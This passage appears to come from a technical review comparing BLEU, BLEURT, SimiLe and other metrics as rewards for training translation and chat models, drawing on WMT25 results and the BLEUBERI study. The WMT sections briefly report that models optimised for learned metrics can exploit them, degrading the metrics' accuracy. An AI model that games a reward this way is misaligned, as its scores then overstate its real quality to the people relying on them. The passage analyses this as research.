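where |r| and |h| are the lengths. The second factor penalises any difference in length. Without it, models wrote long sentences with repeated words, and a penalty for long outputs alone made them too short. An average of vectors also ignores word order, so the reward can't detect a scrambled sentence. The method relies on likelihood training, as part of a mixed loss, to keep the output fluent.

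Wieting and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 208,000 to 284,000 sentence pairs for each of four languages, using MRT with eight candidates per sentence. Translators then rated 200 test sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well each output conveyed the information in the reference.

| Into English from | BLEU: likelihood | BLEU: BLEU reward | BLEU: SimiLe | Rating: likelihood | Rating: BLEU reward | Rating: SimiLe |
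|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.38 | 17.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 27.52 | 27.92 | 28.56 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian | 17.92 | 17.97 | 18.44 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.10 | 15.47 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

The translators rated SimiLe above the BLEU reward for every language except Turkish. The difference was statistically significant for German and Russian and just short of significance for Czech (p = 0.06). SimiLe's advantage over likelihood training was significant only for Russian. Its Turkish output was often repetitive, and the translators rated it significantly below both alternatives. Wieting and colleagues suspect that the reward needs a reasonably good starting model, since the Turkish model started with the lowest BLEU score.

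The average rating across the four languages was 1.03 for both SimiLe and likelihood training, and 1.00 for the BLEU reward. The study is therefore better evidence that SimiLe beats BLEU as a reward than that either improves on likelihood training. The BLEU reward raised BLEU for all four languages but lowered the rating for three, by amounts that could be due to chance. For Turkish, SimiLe raised BLEU by one point while the rating fell by 0.20.

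All these translations were bad. A rating of 1 means "the topic is the same but the meaning is different". One reference reads "We're making the city liveable". The BLEU-rewarded model wrote "We make the City of Life Life", which scored 0, and the SimiLe model wrote "We make the city viable", which scored 3. Differences between outputs this bad may be of little use in choosing between two good translations. The sample also left out sentences where both rewards led to identical output, so it exaggerates how much the choice of reward matters across a whole text.

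In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) started from better models and used the learned metric BLEURT as the reward. For each source sentence, their method generates ten candidates by beam search and picks those with the highest and lowest rewards. It then trains the model until the model's score for the best candidate exceeds its score for the worst by an amount proportional to the gap in reward. Training on only two candidates saves memory, which matters when the metric is also a large network.

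The BLEURT reward raised BLEURT scores for all four language pairs but lowered BLEU for three of them. On Japanese–English, BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75. The BLEU reward raised BLEU by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

Crowd workers then compared pairs of translations from German, Russian and Japanese. For each language and pair of models, three workers judged each of 50 items, and the majority decided the result. The table gives the combined results as the percentage of items the first-named model won, followed by the percentage it lost. The rest were ties.

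| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT reward against likelihood | 24–22 | 21–21 | 23–17 |
| BLEU reward against likelihood | 26–16 | 21–17 | 22–16 |
| BLEURT reward against BLEU reward | 27–23 | 23–23 | 25–22 |

Adequacy means that the translation has the right meaning, and coverage means that nothing is missing. Shu and colleagues conclude that the BLEURT reward improves coverage, improves adequacy less consistently, and does not improve fluency. They also cite Google's result as a sign that a BLEU reward does not improve quality. But the workers in their own study preferred the BLEU-rewarded model to the likelihood model on all three criteria, and its margin on adequacy was wider than the BLEURT-rewarded model's.

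None of these margins is large enough for a firm conclusion. Each row covers at most 150 items, so the widest gap, 26 to 16, is about 15 items. If neither model were better, a gap at least that wide would still occur about 8% of the time. The results are also hard to reconcile. BLEU looks like the better reward for adequacy when each model is compared with likelihood training, but BLEURT does better when the two are compared directly.

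The Japanese results are more informative because BLEU changed so much. Training with the BLEURT reward changed about 12 words or word pieces per sentence and lowered BLEU by 8 points, yet the workers had little preference between the two models. They favored the likelihood model on adequacy (29 to 26) and the BLEURT-rewarded model on fluency (24 to 22) and coverage (22 to 20). If quality had fallen as much as the 8-point drop suggests, their judgments would probably have shown it, even with only 50 items.

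Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. Most of the improvements were words closer in meaning to the reference. They knew which model had produced each translation, and they had picked cases where BLEURT had risen, so the count doesn't show how often a fall in BLEU is harmless. They also found a weakness in BLEURT, whose score could change considerably when one wrong surname replaced another.

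Ive and colleagues' rankings by professionals did not consistently favour the BLEU reward either.

### Why BLEU and human judgement diverge

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing each output with a single reference. Wieting and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "All that stuff sure does take a toll". The BLEU-rewarded model wrote "None of this takes a toll", which means the opposite, and scored 25.98. The SimiLe model wrote "All of this is certain to take its toll" and scored 18.85. In another example, an output with "do not" and "it is" where the reference has "don't" and "it's", plus an extra "it", scored 39.13. A version with "don't" and without the extra "it" scored 78.25.

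Reference translations often stay close to the structure of the source, and BLEU rewards output that makes the same choices, even where a reader would prefer freer wording. BLEU scores are also calculated as if the reference were perfect, although Google's raters gave the human translations an average of only 4.82 out of 6. Those raters knew both languages and could judge against the source. In the two later studies, the raters judged mainly by comparison with the reference, so their ratings may be partly biased toward its wording, as BLEU is.

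BLEU also matches human judgement less closely when the translations are good, as Stap noted. Shu and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn of the systems in the 2019 WMT competition. When the analysis included only the top few systems, the correlation with human ratings fell to zero or below for almost every automatic metric, and BLEU was among the worst. When systems are nearly equal in quality, differences in wording can easily affect the score more than the differences that people care about. Evaluating reward training on familiar text involves this kind of comparison, between a good model and a slightly changed version of it.

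Recent studies of large language models also found disagreements between BLEU and human ratings. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), people rated GPT-4o highest for Hausa (4.46), followed by Claude (4.19) and Gemini (3.37), but Claude had a higher BLEU score than GPT-4o. For Fongbe, people rated GPT-4o and Claude almost equally, at 1.05 and 1.03, while their BLEU scores were 1.87 and 4.97. The study compared only these three systems, too few for a meaningful correlation. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU's agreement with human ratings was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto and moderate in the other direction. The learned metrics MetricX and COMET matched human ratings best, even though their fine-tuning had included no Esperanto.

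The WMT competition tests metrics on a much larger scale, and BLEU did unexpectedly well in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics with human ratings of about 20 systems for each language pair. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations. The system score measures how well a metric agrees with people about which of two systems is better, taking into account how certain the difference is. The segment score measures how often a metric agrees with people about which of two translations of the same source text is better, or whether they are tied.

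| Metric | System score | Segment score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked to rate translations | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control metric that reads only the output | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 |

BLEU did better than COMET-22 and far better than COMETKiwi, which Feng and colleagues used as a reward. COMETKiwi scored below a control metric that uses only the translation, without the source or the reference. In earlier years, learned metrics had usually ranked above BLEU. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the change, but they point out that the 2025 texts were deliberately difficult, the segments were longer and fewer, and the language pairs were more varied.

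Part of the explanation is that some of the competing systems had optimised their translations for automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out, COMET-22's system score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU's, which stayed almost the same at 0.769. Learned metrics had apparently become less accurate because developers were optimising for them, while BLEU was less affected because fewer developers now optimise for it. BLEU would presumably lose that advantage if they all went back to training on it.

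The segment score is closer to a reward's task of ranking several translations of one source. BLEU does reasonably well here too, but the test is only roughly comparable to training. The WMT translations come from many different systems and are often a paragraph long, which gives BLEU more n-grams to count, while the samples in a GRPO group are usually shorter and more alike.

Learned metrics can also disagree with one another for languages with little training data. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the correlation between XCOMET and ratings by GPT-4.1 was 0.436 for Czech–German and −0.008 for English–Bhojpuri. The organisers therefore used chrF++, an overlap metric, for Bhojpuri and Maasai.

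The WMT findings for 2026, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". Compact judges would also cost less to use as rewards than a model like GPT-4.1, but translation models trained on them could learn to exploit them, as has happened with other learned metrics.

### Chat answers, where BLEU agrees with people

*BLEUBERI* reports much better agreement between BLEU and human preferences, but for answers to chat instructions instead of translations. The team took about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers, and left out ties. They had several language models write reference answers, then counted how often the user had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score.

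With five references, BLEU agreed with the user in 74.2% of cases. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, agreed in 76.7%. For a larger one with 27 billion parameters, the paper gives 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its detailed results, so BLEU was either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. Users tend to prefer long answers, and always choosing the longer one agreed with them in 65.1% of cases. BLEU's contribution is therefore closer to its 9-point lead over that method than to its 24-point lead over random choice.

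In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the correct figure of 6.1 billion had a BLEU score of 0.18, and an answer with wrong figures had 0.10. The correct figure and the expected headings both matched n-grams in the reference.

The team then trained three models with GRPO, using BLEU as the reward. From a set of 50,000 instructions, they used the 5,000 for which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote slightly under half of the references in the full set, and language models wrote the rest. The table gives the average score on four instruction-following benchmarks, where another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded the answers.

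| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU produced almost 90% of the reward model's gain for the larger Qwen model and about 60% for the smaller one. For Llama, it did slightly better than the reward model. BLEU is also much faster to compute, taking 0.0008 seconds per answer in its fastest version, compared with 0.0393 seconds for the smaller reward model.

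The random reward serves as a control, like the constant reward in Choshen and colleagues' experiment. With it, the larger Qwen model gained only 1 point and the smaller one lost 4.3. The gains from BLEU must therefore come from information in the reward, not just from further training.

But supervised fine-tuning on the same references, without a reward, worked at least as well. With as many training steps as GRPO, it beat the BLEU reward by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and 3.9 on the smaller one, and came within 0.1 points of it on Llama. On the learned metrics, supervised fine-tuning also beat a BLEU reward in Feng and colleagues' translation experiments.

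Two people also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model after training with each reward, without knowing which model had written which answer. One annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as good or better in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. The second annotator therefore preferred the answer from the model trained with the reward model in 47.5% of cases, and if more than 5% of the judgements were ties, the BLEU-trained model lost more often than it won. Both annotators were co-authors, although they had not seen any outputs beforehand. Their agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The test makes a large difference in quality unlikely, but it can't establish that the two rewards are equally good.

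Training with BLEU also led the models to begin many answers with "Certainly!". The larger Qwen model did so in 27% of its answers and the smaller one in 52%, although the phrase appears in fewer than 1% of the references. The team thinks that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from pre-training. Training with the reward model had much the same effect with "Sure!", so the problem is not specific to BLEU. The team removed such openers before the human comparison.

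The results depend heavily on the references. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU matched users' choices in over 72% of cases. With references from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, it matched them in only 60.9%, less often than simply choosing the longer answer. A strong model can also write unsuitable references. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with. The larger Qwen model scored 34.6 after training on 1,000 instructions with those references, barely above its starting point, compared with 45.3 with the original references. BLEU also matched users' choices poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where the same correct result can take many forms.

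BLEU is better suited to judging chat answers than translations from strong systems. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena comparison often come from models of very different ability, and one may contain wrong facts or ignore the requested format, which changes many n-grams. Two good translations of a sentence have nearly the same content, so most of the n-grams that differ reflect word choice. Chat answers are also longer, so a single synonym affects the score less, and five references cover more of the acceptable wordings than one does. The models in the training experiments started with little or no instruction tuning, so they could gain a lot just by learning what a proper answer looks like. A strong translation model already knows what a proper translation looks like, and *BLEUBERI* lists multilingual tasks among those where varied wording makes BLEU unreliable.
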